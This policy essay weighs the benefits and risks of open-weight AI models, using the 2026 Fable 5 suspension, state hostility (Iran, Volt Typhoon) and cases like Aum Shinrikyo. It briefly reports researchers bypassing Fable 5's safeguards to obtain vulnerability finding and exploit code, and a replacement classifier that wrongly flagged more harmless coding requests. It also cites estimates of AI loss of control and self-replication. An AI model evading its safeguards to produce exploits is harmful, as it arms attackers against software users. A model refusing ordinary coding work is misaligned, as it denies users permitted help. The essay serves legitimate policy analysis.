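That answer has a weakness, because an old open model loses its value to an attacker only when the attacker can get something better. If governments everywhere blocked stronger open models, the last one published would remain the best that many hostile actors could get, and its permanence would matter for longer. But if only the United States blocked them, attackers could download the next Chinese model. The voluntary framework depends on companies wanting to please the US government, and "China doesn't care about that," according to a source quoted in Axios'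 *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Refusing the next release would still be worthwhile in many cases, because it would hold attackers' tools at their present level while defences improved. But small increases in risk add up, and a regulator may never refuse a release unless she also compares every new model with the tools available at some fixed date.

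## The case that permanence protects users from those who control closed models

If a regulator stops a developer from publishing a model's weights, the developer and its government keep control over who can use the model. People who worry about hostile users see that control as a safeguard, but companies and governments can change their aims too. A customer of a closed model can then lose access that nobody could take from someone holding a published copy.

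The concern that a peaceful state might turn hostile also applies to the companies and governments that decide who may use a closed model. They will probably still exist in ten years, and even those that mean well now may have different aims by then. Customers can do little about such a change because the model runs on somebody else's servers. A downloaded copy frees them from that dependence for as long as the model remains useful.

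The provider of a closed model can harm its customers without becoming hostile. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that a provider's update can change how a model performs, forcing a business to repeat its tests, whereas downloaded weights stay fixed. A court can also order a provider to disclose conversations stored on its servers. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*.

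### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access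 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in this finding, said that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

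Lawyers have questioned the order's legal basis. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

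On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after it disappeared. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. According to DW, Lutnick tied the change to promises by Anthropic in a letter seen by Reuters, including a promise to proactively look for and address security problems. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

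Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The suspension shows that a government can withdraw a closed model worldwide in one evening. It doesn't show that the government had turned against the model's users or was wrong to act. Officials who suspect a serious weakness may have good reason to act before they can confirm it, and people who fear hostile users want officials to have this power. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Still, foreign companies that relied on Fable 5 for harmless work lost access to it, whether or not the order was wise.

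If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government could have stopped Anthropic from publishing a successor, but it could not have switched off copies people had already downloaded. Export law might not have applied either. The Harvard essay mentions an exception for widely disseminated software, which would probably fit published weights more easily than a model on a private server.

### AI sovereignty

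AI sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using and adapting the AI it depends on without permission from a foreign company or government. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the suspension had made potential customers, especially in Europe, wonder whether to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. More American companies had begun discussing open models too. Saif Khan, an analyst quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result, at least on the margin.

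Some governments were already moving this way. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral presents its open releases as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Danish, Bulgarian and Polish national projects have built on Mistral's models, according to the Consensus Drift blog post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that a Japanese government programme helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Kahn cited a Financial Times report that advisers to Andy Burnham, then expected to become Britain's prime minister, were drafting a strategy to reduce dependence on large American technology companies.

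The suppliers of open weights can also change their minds. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release, according to a Reuters report summarised by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Nine days later President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai.

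On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the criteria for large models include training that took 10^26 computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size criterion. The restrictions would not cover access through apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use a restricted model as a service but would lose the chance to own a copy.

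The rules were still a draft, with consultation open until 15 November, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so. Alibaba had meanwhile released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

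Washington took away a model that people were already using. Beijing's draft could stop the next Chinese release, but Rakuten would keep its copy of DeepSeek V3. Permanence therefore protects the models a country has already downloaded but doesn't guarantee it a better one next year. This supports the warning by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another.

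### Concentration of power

A related argument is that published weights could help people resist a small group, such as a company's leaders or a faction within a government, that uses advanced AI to seize power. If only that group controls the most capable systems, it can use them against its opponents and deny those opponents access. With published weights, the opponents would have a capable model that the group could not switch off.

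The July 2026 industry letter makes a milder version of this argument. In a passage that Willison quotes, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They are worried about competition and security breaches. Their point extends to coups only if access to a published model would help people resist one.

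In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) treats that possibility as a small part of a wider comparison. He considers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, and estimates that publishing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed and well guarded.

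Most of these deaths come from a slightly higher chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and the added chance of a similar pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, which gives a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest of his total must come from a higher probability or from pandemics worse than COVID-19, and he stresses that rare, extreme events account for much of the risk. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, calculated that 100,000 deaths would add about 4 per cent to the yearly toll expected from the record since 1900.

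Greenblatt weighs this against the chance, which he estimates at roughly 30 per cent, that humans lose control of far more powerful AI systems. He thinks AI may kill 20 per cent of humanity in expectation, from loss of control and other causes. Open weights could reduce the danger because researchers outside the leading companies can freely retrain a published model and study its internal workings. Wider access also makes the public more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks would help to prevent a coup as well.

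Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. If open weights reduced that toll by even one part in 16,000, they would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of the extra deaths he expects from misuse. An effect that small is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

Greenblatt concludes that the benefits of publishing such models probably outweigh the deaths. He won't campaign for their release, because the deaths are a serious harm and the gain is uncertain, but he advises people who mainly fear losing control of AI not to campaign against it. He expects to change his mind once models can make progress in AI algorithms perhaps 1.5 times faster, or can replicate and sustain themselves without human help. He wrote this in June 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since then.

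His conclusion depends heavily on his distrust of gatekeepers. He writes that the deaths would probably not be worth accepting if he expected governments and AI companies to handle future risks well. The benefits would also be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. His estimate leaves out lost access and national sovereignty.

### How far a published copy protects its owner

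A published model protects users better against interruption than against domination. A hospital that uses one to sort documents can keep doing so for years, because the model will work as well as it did on the first day. For someone resisting a hostile government, the model's value depends on how it compares with that government's newest one. According to the Atlantic Council, Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in mid-July 2026, behind Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That is close enough to be useful, but the gap would grow if new open releases stopped.

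Hardware is another weak point. The Atlantic Council describes laptops, due on sale in autumn 2026, that can run models of about 120 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is more than 20 times that size and needs servers full of advanced chips, which few countries make. A government that can block exports of a model can also block exports of chips. Chips already in a customer's own building would keep working, so the harm would come more slowly, but a customer who rents chips from a foreign cloud company could lose access as abruptly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. Lawfare compares China's open-weight models with the subsidised telecoms equipment it once supplied abroad, and says the models are useless without the infrastructure around them.

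The law can also restrict users directly. If the US government barred American firms from using Chinese models, firms would still have the files they had downloaded, but most would stop using them.

Newly hostile governments can also use published models. A hostile government that controls a leading AI developer gains little from an older open model, while the people it cuts off from closed models may gain a lot. Releasing weights therefore protects users most when those who control closed models become hostile, and does the most damage when the newly hostile party is a capable state without a strong model of its own.

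Instead of publishing weights, a developer could guard against withdrawal by licensing them to selected allied governments. No single party could then cut off everyone's access, and the weights would not be public, though a recipient might leak them or turn hostile. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed that at least Western governments adopt common standards in exchange for shared access. That would help only while the members kept the agreement.

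### Evidence that would show which effect is larger

The Fable 5 suspension is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often gatekeepers will withdraw models. A record of every such withdrawal, including its length, reason and number of legitimate users affected, would help. Researchers could also compare companies that had an open model ready in June 2026 with those that did not. Losses from the suspension may turn out to be modest, because Opus 4.8 and other companies' models were still available. A country losing access to every leading closed model for a year would be a harder test.

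Researchers need cases of misuse that show the marginal risk. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It would be especially useful to know whether any of those hackers had turned to DeepSeek after a closed provider banned them.

Evidence on seizures of power will be much scarcer. Researchers could study countries where a government has already turned on its critics, and check whether those critics used open models after losing access to closed ones and whether the police used the same models for surveillance.

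Good estimates of how often each kind of change happens would not be enough to decide whether to release a model's weights, because the harms differ so much in size. Most customers who go nineteen days without a model lose time and money, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill millions. If a model offers no serious help with weapons that could cause a pandemic, a modest risk of losing access could be enough to justify publishing its weights. If it does, supporters of release would need to show that the benefits outweigh something like Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year.

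## How often capable states become hostile

Nobody keeps a register of friendly states that became enemies, so a regulator weighing future hostility has to estimate how often it happens from individual cases and from statistics on what new leaders do. Iran is a good first case because the United States equipped it when the two countries were friendly and, since Iran became hostile, has spent more than four decades trying to limit what it can do.

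### Iran before and after 1979

In 1967, when the pro-Western Shah ruled Iran, the United States supplied a small research reactor for a nuclear centre in Tehran. It came with 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel and shielded rooms for making medical isotopes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tehran Research Reactor* describes the fuel as weapon-grade.

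In 1974 the Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcat fighters with spare parts and missiles for $2 billion, according to The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat Is One of Iran's Favorite Fighter Jets*. The first arrived in January 1976, according to The Space Review, and the US Navy trained Iranian crews while deliveries continued. Iran received 79.

The 1979 revolution replaced the Shah with an Islamic Republic hostile to the United States. The new government inherited the reactor and the aircraft. Washington could not take them back, but it could cut off the supplies they needed.

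The United States stopped sending fuel for the reactor after the revolution, according to PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010). In 1987 Iran agreed a $5.5 million deal with Argentina for a new reactor core. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversaw the transfer under its *Additional Supply Agreement*, which came into force in December 1988. Engineers converted the reactor to fuel of just under 20 per cent enrichment, which is much harder to use in a bomb. NTI dates the conversion to 1987, whereas Iran Watch's *Teheran Nuclear Research Center (TNRC)* puts it in the early 1990s. The American cut-off therefore delayed Iran's refuelling by several years and left it with less dangerous fuel.

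It did not stop Iran from misusing the reactor. NTI says that between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists secretly experimented with reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium, on material irradiated in the reactor. They also irradiated uranium targets there without telling inspectors, according to NTI's *Tehran Nuclear Research Center (TNRC)*. The quantities were small. At full capacity the reactor can make about 600 grams of plutonium a year, so it would need more than 13 years to make 8 kilograms, the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb.

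Iran ran short of reactor fuel again around 2010. The IAEA had proposed that Iran hand over most of its low-enriched uranium for Russia and France to turn into reactor fuel. Iran agreed, then backed out and said it would make the fuel itself. That gave it a civilian reason to enrich uranium to nearly 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By January 2014 it had made enough of this uranium for one nuclear weapon, if enriched further, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). It later converted much of the stock into reactor fuel under an interim agreement with six powers. Withholding fuel had slowed Iran's programme in the 1980s, but by the 2010s it had helped to justify a more dangerous one.

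The F-14s depended even more heavily on their maker. Task & Purpose reports that Iran lost access to parts and manufacturer support overnight, and the new government imprisoned or removed many of its F-14 pilots. The jet still became a major asset of the new regime's air force. Suciu's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?* reports that Iran kept some aircraft flying by stripping others and making its own parts. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* adds that Iran bought parts from dealers, some of whom had obtained them as US government surplus, and from the US government itself during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

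After retiring its own F-14s in 2006, the United States shredded many of them so that Iran could not get the parts. Smuggling attempts continued, and in 2007 American police arrested a man for sending F-14 parts bound for Tehran to Malaysia. Jalopnik reports that Iran had at most ten F-14s left in early 2024, and that nobody outside Iran knew how many could fly. Israeli drones destroyed two in June 2025.

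### What a supplier of weights could withhold

Iran often evaded the embargo, but a shortage of parts still wore down its F-14 fleet. Model weights do not wear out, and whoever holds them does not depend on the developer for supplies or repairs. A state can also copy a model at almost no cost and pass it to an ally, whereas Iran could not use its F-14s to make more.

Running published weights still requires chips, and chips wear out, so a chip embargo would work rather like the embargo on aircraft parts. It would take effect slowly, and some chips would be smuggled in. The developer itself can withhold only better models. How much that matters depends on how fast the old model loses its value.

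According to the Washington Institute, American pressure kept the Shah from obtaining plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, although he was friendly to the United States and Iran had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and accepted inspections. If he had obtained an enrichment plant, the Islamic Republic would have inherited that too, and the fuel cut-off of 1979 would have mattered much less.

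American officials had other reasons to refuse, including a general wish to stop such plants from spreading, so the refusal doesn't prove they foresaw a revolution. But they supplied a reactor of modest military value and held back the technology that would have helped most with a bomb. A rule for weights based on both the severity of the harm and the chance of a change of government would make a similar distinction. Iran eventually built its own enrichment plants, so the refusal only delayed the problem.

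### From cases to rates

The US arming of Iran is well known because it went badly for the United States. Washington has armed many other governments that stayed friendly, and those cases get much less attention. Estimating how often capable states become hostile would require counting all the states that held dangerous technology, including those whose aims never changed.

Two public datasets provide partial evidence on how often capable states become hostile. Archigos records when each national leader since 1875 took and left office. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries' political institutions each year, and its 2025 report counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic. Neither dataset gives a rate of hostility, because both describe domestic politics. A new prime minister usually maintains the country's friendly relations,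 and some autocracies are dependable allies.

Political scientists have studied how states' foreign policy changes after a new leader takes office. In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) measured foreign policy by votes in the United Nations General Assembly. They found that a country's votes are more likely to shift when the new leader relies on a different part of society for support than the previous leader did, and that the shift tends to be larger outside democracies. Later work by Matthew DiLorenzo and Bryan Rooney, summarised by Old Dominion University, found that turnover affects UN voting under a wide range of international conditions, so outside pressure does not seem to prevent new leaders from changing policy.

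Democracies appear to have steadier foreign policies than other states. Mattes (2023) argues in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* that democracies' foreign policies change less than people suppose, even when voters replace one president with another of very different commitments. This is a reason to assign a democracy a lower probability of turning hostile, but it is less clear whether it justifies leaving democracies out of an assessment. It also applies only while the country remains a democracy.

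A country can change how it votes at the UN with little consequence and without becoming anyone's enemy. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) reviews studies of more consequential behaviour. They find that after a change of leader, states are more likely to enter an international conflict, partly because the new leader wants a reputation for resolve and opponents want to test it. States are also more likely to end a war or trade dispute that the previous leader had kept going. New leaders also leave alliances and switch trading partners more often.

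Mehrl then tested whether a country's arms suppliers sell it less after its leader changes, since a new leader may make it less predictable. He found no consistent fall in orders for major conventional weapons from 1950 to 2022. He also didn't find the expected drop when he looked separately at changes that brought a new coalition to power, changes in autocracies, and changes in autocracies where one person holds most of the power.

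One reading is that the suppliers are right, and a change of leader seldom turns a customer into a threat. Mehrl also discusses another, that exporters use arms sales for influence and may want to keep a hold on a new government. The second reading weakens the comparison with weights, because an aircraft seller can risk supplying an unknown leader who will need parts next year, while a developer cannot take back weights it has released. Arms suppliers can also reconsider. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, Russia and China went on supplying it, but Israel, the Netherlands and South Korea, which had sold it weapons in the preceding five years, have not appeared among its reported suppliers since.

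A regulator can combine these findings into a rough estimate, though she would have to guess some of the numbers. Suppose 100 states can use a model and their leaders last five years on average, so 20 take office each year. Suppose a quarter of them bring in a new coalition, and one in 20 of those turns the country against a particular supplier. That gives one hostile turn every four years, or 0.25 per cent per state per year. For a group of ten capable states over ten years, the chance of at least one such turn is

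1 − (1 − 0.0025)^100 ≈ 22 per cent

If one new coalition in five turned the country hostile, the overall chance of hostility would be 63 per cent, and if only one in 100 did, it would be 5 per cent. The research supports the assumption that most changes of leader matter little and a few matter a great deal, but it doesn't supply the fraction of new coalitions that turn a country hostile, on which the result mainly depends. Historians could estimate that fraction by following every state that received, say, American combat aircraft after 1950 and recording which ones the United States later placed under an arms embargo.

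### Hostility that waits for a war

Counting changes of leader misses states that would behave differently in a war under the same leader. The best official description of a plan for such a change is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI issued this advisory (AA24-038A) with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. It describes a hacking group known as Volt Typhoon, which the agencies say works for the Chinese state, though China denies this.

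The agencies confirmed that the group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Unusually for spies, the hackers mostly collected passwords, studied the network and then kept quiet. They returned to the same victims over several years to check that their access still worked, and in one case they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

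The American agencies judged from this pattern, with high confidence, that the hackers wanted access to the systems that run physical equipment so they could disrupt them. The agencies expected the disruption to come "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States". In one confirmed case the hackers had already reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

This assessment comes from one side of a rivalry, and the attack it describes has not happened. If it is right, Chinese leaders have already decided what they might do in a crisis, so the important probability is that a crisis will come, not that they will change their minds. Such a state would look restrained in every year before the war, and an analyst who took that restraint as evidence of peaceful aims would be wrong.

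The agencies urge companies to find and remove the intruders, but nobody can remove a released model from a foreign ministry's servers. An American open-weight release would probably add little to Volt Typhoon's abilities, though. The group used administrative tools already installed on its victims' machines and often relied on published code to exploit known flaws, and a Chinese state agency can also use Chinese models.

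During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, hackers linked to Iranian intelligence appear to have moved from gathering intelligence to helping choose targets, although neither country's government had changed. Amazon's security researchers reported that November that the hackers had set up a server in May and used it on 17 June, four days into the war, to reach live feeds from security cameras in Jerusalem. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at the city, and Israeli officials warned the same day that Iran was using hacked cameras to improve its aim. These events don't prove that any particular missile depended on a camera.

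One war can draw in several governments, so states tend to turn hostile in the same few years. A model released earlier would be most likely to be used in those years.

### States that gave weapons up

States can also become less threatening. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. The end of the war in Angola and the decline of Soviet influence had removed much of the reason for having the bombs. Some historians also think the white minority government didn't want to leave them to the majority government that would follow. If so, it judged its own country's future rulers much as a regulator would have to judge the future holders of model weights.

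In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to abandon Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams began flying out nuclear equipment within weeks. Gaddafi was overthrown in 2011, and civil war followed. By then the centrifuges were gone, so the militias that fought over his arsenals could not take over a nuclear programme.

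When South Africa and Libya gave up their nuclear weapons programs, others could verify it. Inspectors counted South Africa's uranium, and Libya's centrifuges went to Tennessee. A government could delete its copy of a downloaded AI model, but it could not prove that it had done so, and it could download the same file again later.

Benign changes matter for the estimate because hostile states do not stay hostile for ever. If each friendly state has a 0.25 per cent chance of turning hostile in a given year, and each hostile one has a 2.5 per cent chance of turning friendly, the hostile share settles at

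0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.5) ≈ 9 per cent

With these invented figures, hostility lasts 40 years on average, not far from Iran's 47 so far. If it lasted only ten years, the share of hostile states would settle at about 2.4 per cent. The duration of hostility therefore matters as much as how often it starts, and a regulator who counts only the states that turn hostile will overestimate the number of enemies. But subtracting the states that make peace would underestimate the danger, because peace made in 2035 reduces it only from then on and doesn't undo an attack made in 2032.

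### Hostility to a rival and willingness to kill on a large scale

A state can be an enemy without wanting to cause mass deaths. Iran has armed militias, hacked foreign companies and exchanged missiles with Israel, but it has not attacked anyone with a nuclear or biological weapon. The Americans who studied the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon expected it to cut off power and water. Such an attack could kill people, but its aim would probably be to slow an army's movement or frighten the public. A pandemic would be of little use for either purpose, since it would spread to the attacker's own population and invite retaliation from other countries.

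The regulator therefore needs a separate probability for each harm. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hostile while a model is still useful. If half of hostile states would use the model to attack infrastructure, the chance of such an attack is 5 per cent. If one in 1,000 would release a pandemic virus, the chance of a release is 0.01 per cent, which is 500 times lower. Changes in the intentions of states could be an important part of the risk from a model that helps mainly with hacking. They add less to the risk from a model that helps with pathogens, where the main concern is smaller groups that retaliation wouldn't deter.

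The gap narrows when a regime is close to collapse, because its leaders may have nothing left to lose, and when a state's weapons workers disperse after a defeat, as officials feared would happen in Russia in the 1990s. UN voting records don't capture either situation.

### Can anyone know what a state will want?

In a 1978 article, the American political scientist Robert Jervis discussed the security dilemma, in which one state's preparations for defence frighten its neighbours into arming. He pointed out that a government sure that its neighbour is peaceful now might still worry, because leaders get replaced and people change their minds. He did not think this made conflict inevitable. Where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying the defensive kind.

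That solution works poorly for AI because a state can download a model that finds software flaws without showing whether it intends to repair or exploit them. The state also doesn't have to disclose the download.

Sebastian Rosato goes further than Jervis in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), rejecting the view of many scholars that great powers can reach confident conclusions about one another's intentions. He argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, and that great powers will therefore go on competing. *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics* (Irfan, 2023), a review of the book in which Rosato developed the idea, identifies two grounds for it. States hide the relevant information, and even perfect information about today's aims would leave what Rosato calls the problem of the future.

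His book re-examines relationships that are supposed to show mutual trust, such as those between Britain and the United States at the turn of the twentieth century and between the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. Rosato finds that in each case the two sides mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the original article, predicts that such doubts will push great powers to build up forces and alliances, leading to arms races and perhaps wars.

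Four scholars answered him in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Their earlier work suggests why they would disagree. Andrew Kydd has argued that a peaceful state can earn trust through gestures that an aggressor would be unwilling to make, and he sees the Soviet Union's concessions in the late 1980s as an example. Mark Haas thinks leaders judge one another largely by ideology, which outsiders can observe. John Owen has argued that liberal states recognise each other as peaceful, and Charles Glaser has argued that a rational state should use whatever information it has about another's motives. If any of them is right, estimates of future hostility should be much lower for some states than for others.

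Rosato's argument is stronger against certainty about other states' intentions than against estimates of them. He may be right that no great power can be confident about another, but a regulator does not need confidence to say that Canada is less likely than Iran to attack the United States in the next ten years. His examples also make it hard to predict war from mistrust. On his account, Britain and the United States distrusted each other around 1900, but did not fight.

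The possibility that a state's intentions will change is a harder problem to answer, and research on leadership turnover gives it some support. A costly signal is evidence about the leader who sends it. Gorbachev's concessions were good evidence of his own intentions but revealed very little about who would govern Russia in 2022. Institutions that outlast a leader are better evidence over the lifetime of a model, so the steadiness of democracies matters more here than any particular president's goodwill.

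A recent exchange about China complicates the older debate. In *Correspondence*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (August 2026) argued over an article that read Chinese official statements as evidence of stable aims. The article's critics replied that China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed the same, and they cited its clashes with its neighbours.

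A state's intent may depend on its capability rather than vary separately from it, as a simple grid of the two suggests. A state may have seemed peaceful mainly because it could not have won a fight. An open-weight model that made an attack more likely to succeed could also make that state more willing to attempt one. In that case, an analyst who measured its intentions before the release would have set the probability of hostility too low. One model would probably have only a slight effect on a great power, but the effect could be larger for a middling state that has a grievance and has lacked the means to act on it.

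## How individuals, groups and insiders come to want harm

Regulators can list the states that might turn hostile, but they have no equivalent list of small actors such as cults, criminal gangs, lone attackers and people who work in sensitive laboratories. These actors far outnumber states, their aims can change within months, and the police watch only a few of them before they act.

The motives of individuals, groups and insiders are often short-lived, so a list of known enemies soon goes out of date. Suppose that 100 of the people able to use a model want to commit mass murder, and that each holds that wish for two years on average before giving it up, dying or going to prison. If the total stays steady, 50 new people take up the wish every year. Over the ten years after the model's release, 600 people will have held it, only 100 of whom held it on the release date. By contrast, if ten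 states are hostile and their hostility lasts 40 years on average, only two or three more would become hostile over the same ten years. A list made on the release date would then include about four in five of the states that were hostile at some point in the decade.

Regulators do not need to know who wishes to cause harm if they know how common that wish is, as with Bostrom's population of mixed motives. If they rely on a watch list, they will miss five people out of six.

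### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a well-documented example of a peaceful group that came to want mass deaths. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with former members, some of whom were on death row. The cult grew out of a yoga studio that its founder, later known as Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in 1984. His early sermons forbade killing. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 followers.

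| Date | Inside Aum | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | A follower drowns during training, and the leaders secretly burn his body | Nothing |
| February 1989 | Members strangle a witness to that death who wants to leave | Nothing |
| August 1989 | Asahara has already preached that killing people can save their souls | Tokyo grants Aum legal status as a religion |
| November 1989 | Members kill a lawyer who represents followers' families, along with his wife and baby son | A missing family, and an Aum badge in their flat |
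| February 1990 | Asahara takes defeat as proof that the public is not worth saving | All 25 Aum candidates for parliament lose, and Asahara gets 1,783 of about 500,000 votes |
| Spring 1990 | Members spray what they hope is a deadly toxin near parliament and Narita airport | Nothing, because it harms nobody |
| March 1995 | Members release the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway | 13 people dead and about 6,000 treated in hospital |

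According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the election defeat appears to have triggered Aum's shift from surviving the apocalypse to starting it, but Aum had already killed four people before then. Danzig and colleagues report that Asahara had decided in 1989 to hasten the apocalypse. They say he saw the election as a chance to control Japan without attacking it, and reasoned that a defeat would be a sign from God to go ahead with destruction. After the roughly $7 million campaign failed, he ordered his followers to obtain the toxin.

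An analyst who assessed Aum in August 1989 would have found a growing religion that had just won official recognition. Its plan for violence depended on an event six months away. Later changes gave even less warning. Aum dismantled its weapons facilities in late 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and started again in 1992. Bleek attributes the restart to Asahara's whims more than to any outside event. Danzig and colleagues found it hard to reconstruct Aum's intentions and abilities even years later, and they think anyone who tried to assess them at the time would probably have misjudged them.

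Aum got much of its scientific skill by recruiting people who already had it. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological programme, had been a graduate student working on viruses at Kyoto University. Other senior members included a doctor, a chemist and a physics graduate who had worked for a steel company. Their universities had trained them for ordinary careers. An assessor in 1986 would not have identified them as a threat by studying either what cults could do or what young scientists wanted.

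Danzig and colleagues judge that the police were plainly lax about Aum Shinrikyo. Officers collected samples in 1993, after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even so, occasional investigations, and sometimes just the fear of one, considerably slowed the weapons work. Arrests in 1990, unrelated to weapons, interrupted the programme for more than a year. Police pressure can therefore delay a group whose intent nobody has understood, provided the group does something that draws attention, such as buying land or making a smell. Running a downloaded model on a private computer doesn't draw that kind of attention.

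### People who already have access

An insider already has the skills and equipment that a cult has to gather. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. Peter Bergen recounts in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel that the FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins solely responsible. Ivins researched biological weapons for the US government and had authorised access to secure laboratories.

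Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, so the attribution also depends on the rest of the investigation. Either the government had vetted the attacker and given him access, as the FBI's conclusion implies, or somebody else with access to anthrax and the skill to prepare it was never caught. In either case, the attacks are not evidence that officials can tell which experts are safe.

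Employers sometimes do notice that an insider's views have become dangerous. Bergen describes Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan dismissed from its programme in 1999 because of his militant views. Before September 2001 he met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and showed him a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb, though it was a very long way from a weapon. Dismissing Mahmood had ended his access to laboratories and materials, but Pakistan could not take away what he knew. Published weights are similar, because an employer who grows suspicious of a scientist can cancel her laboratory pass but cannot delete the model on her computer at home.

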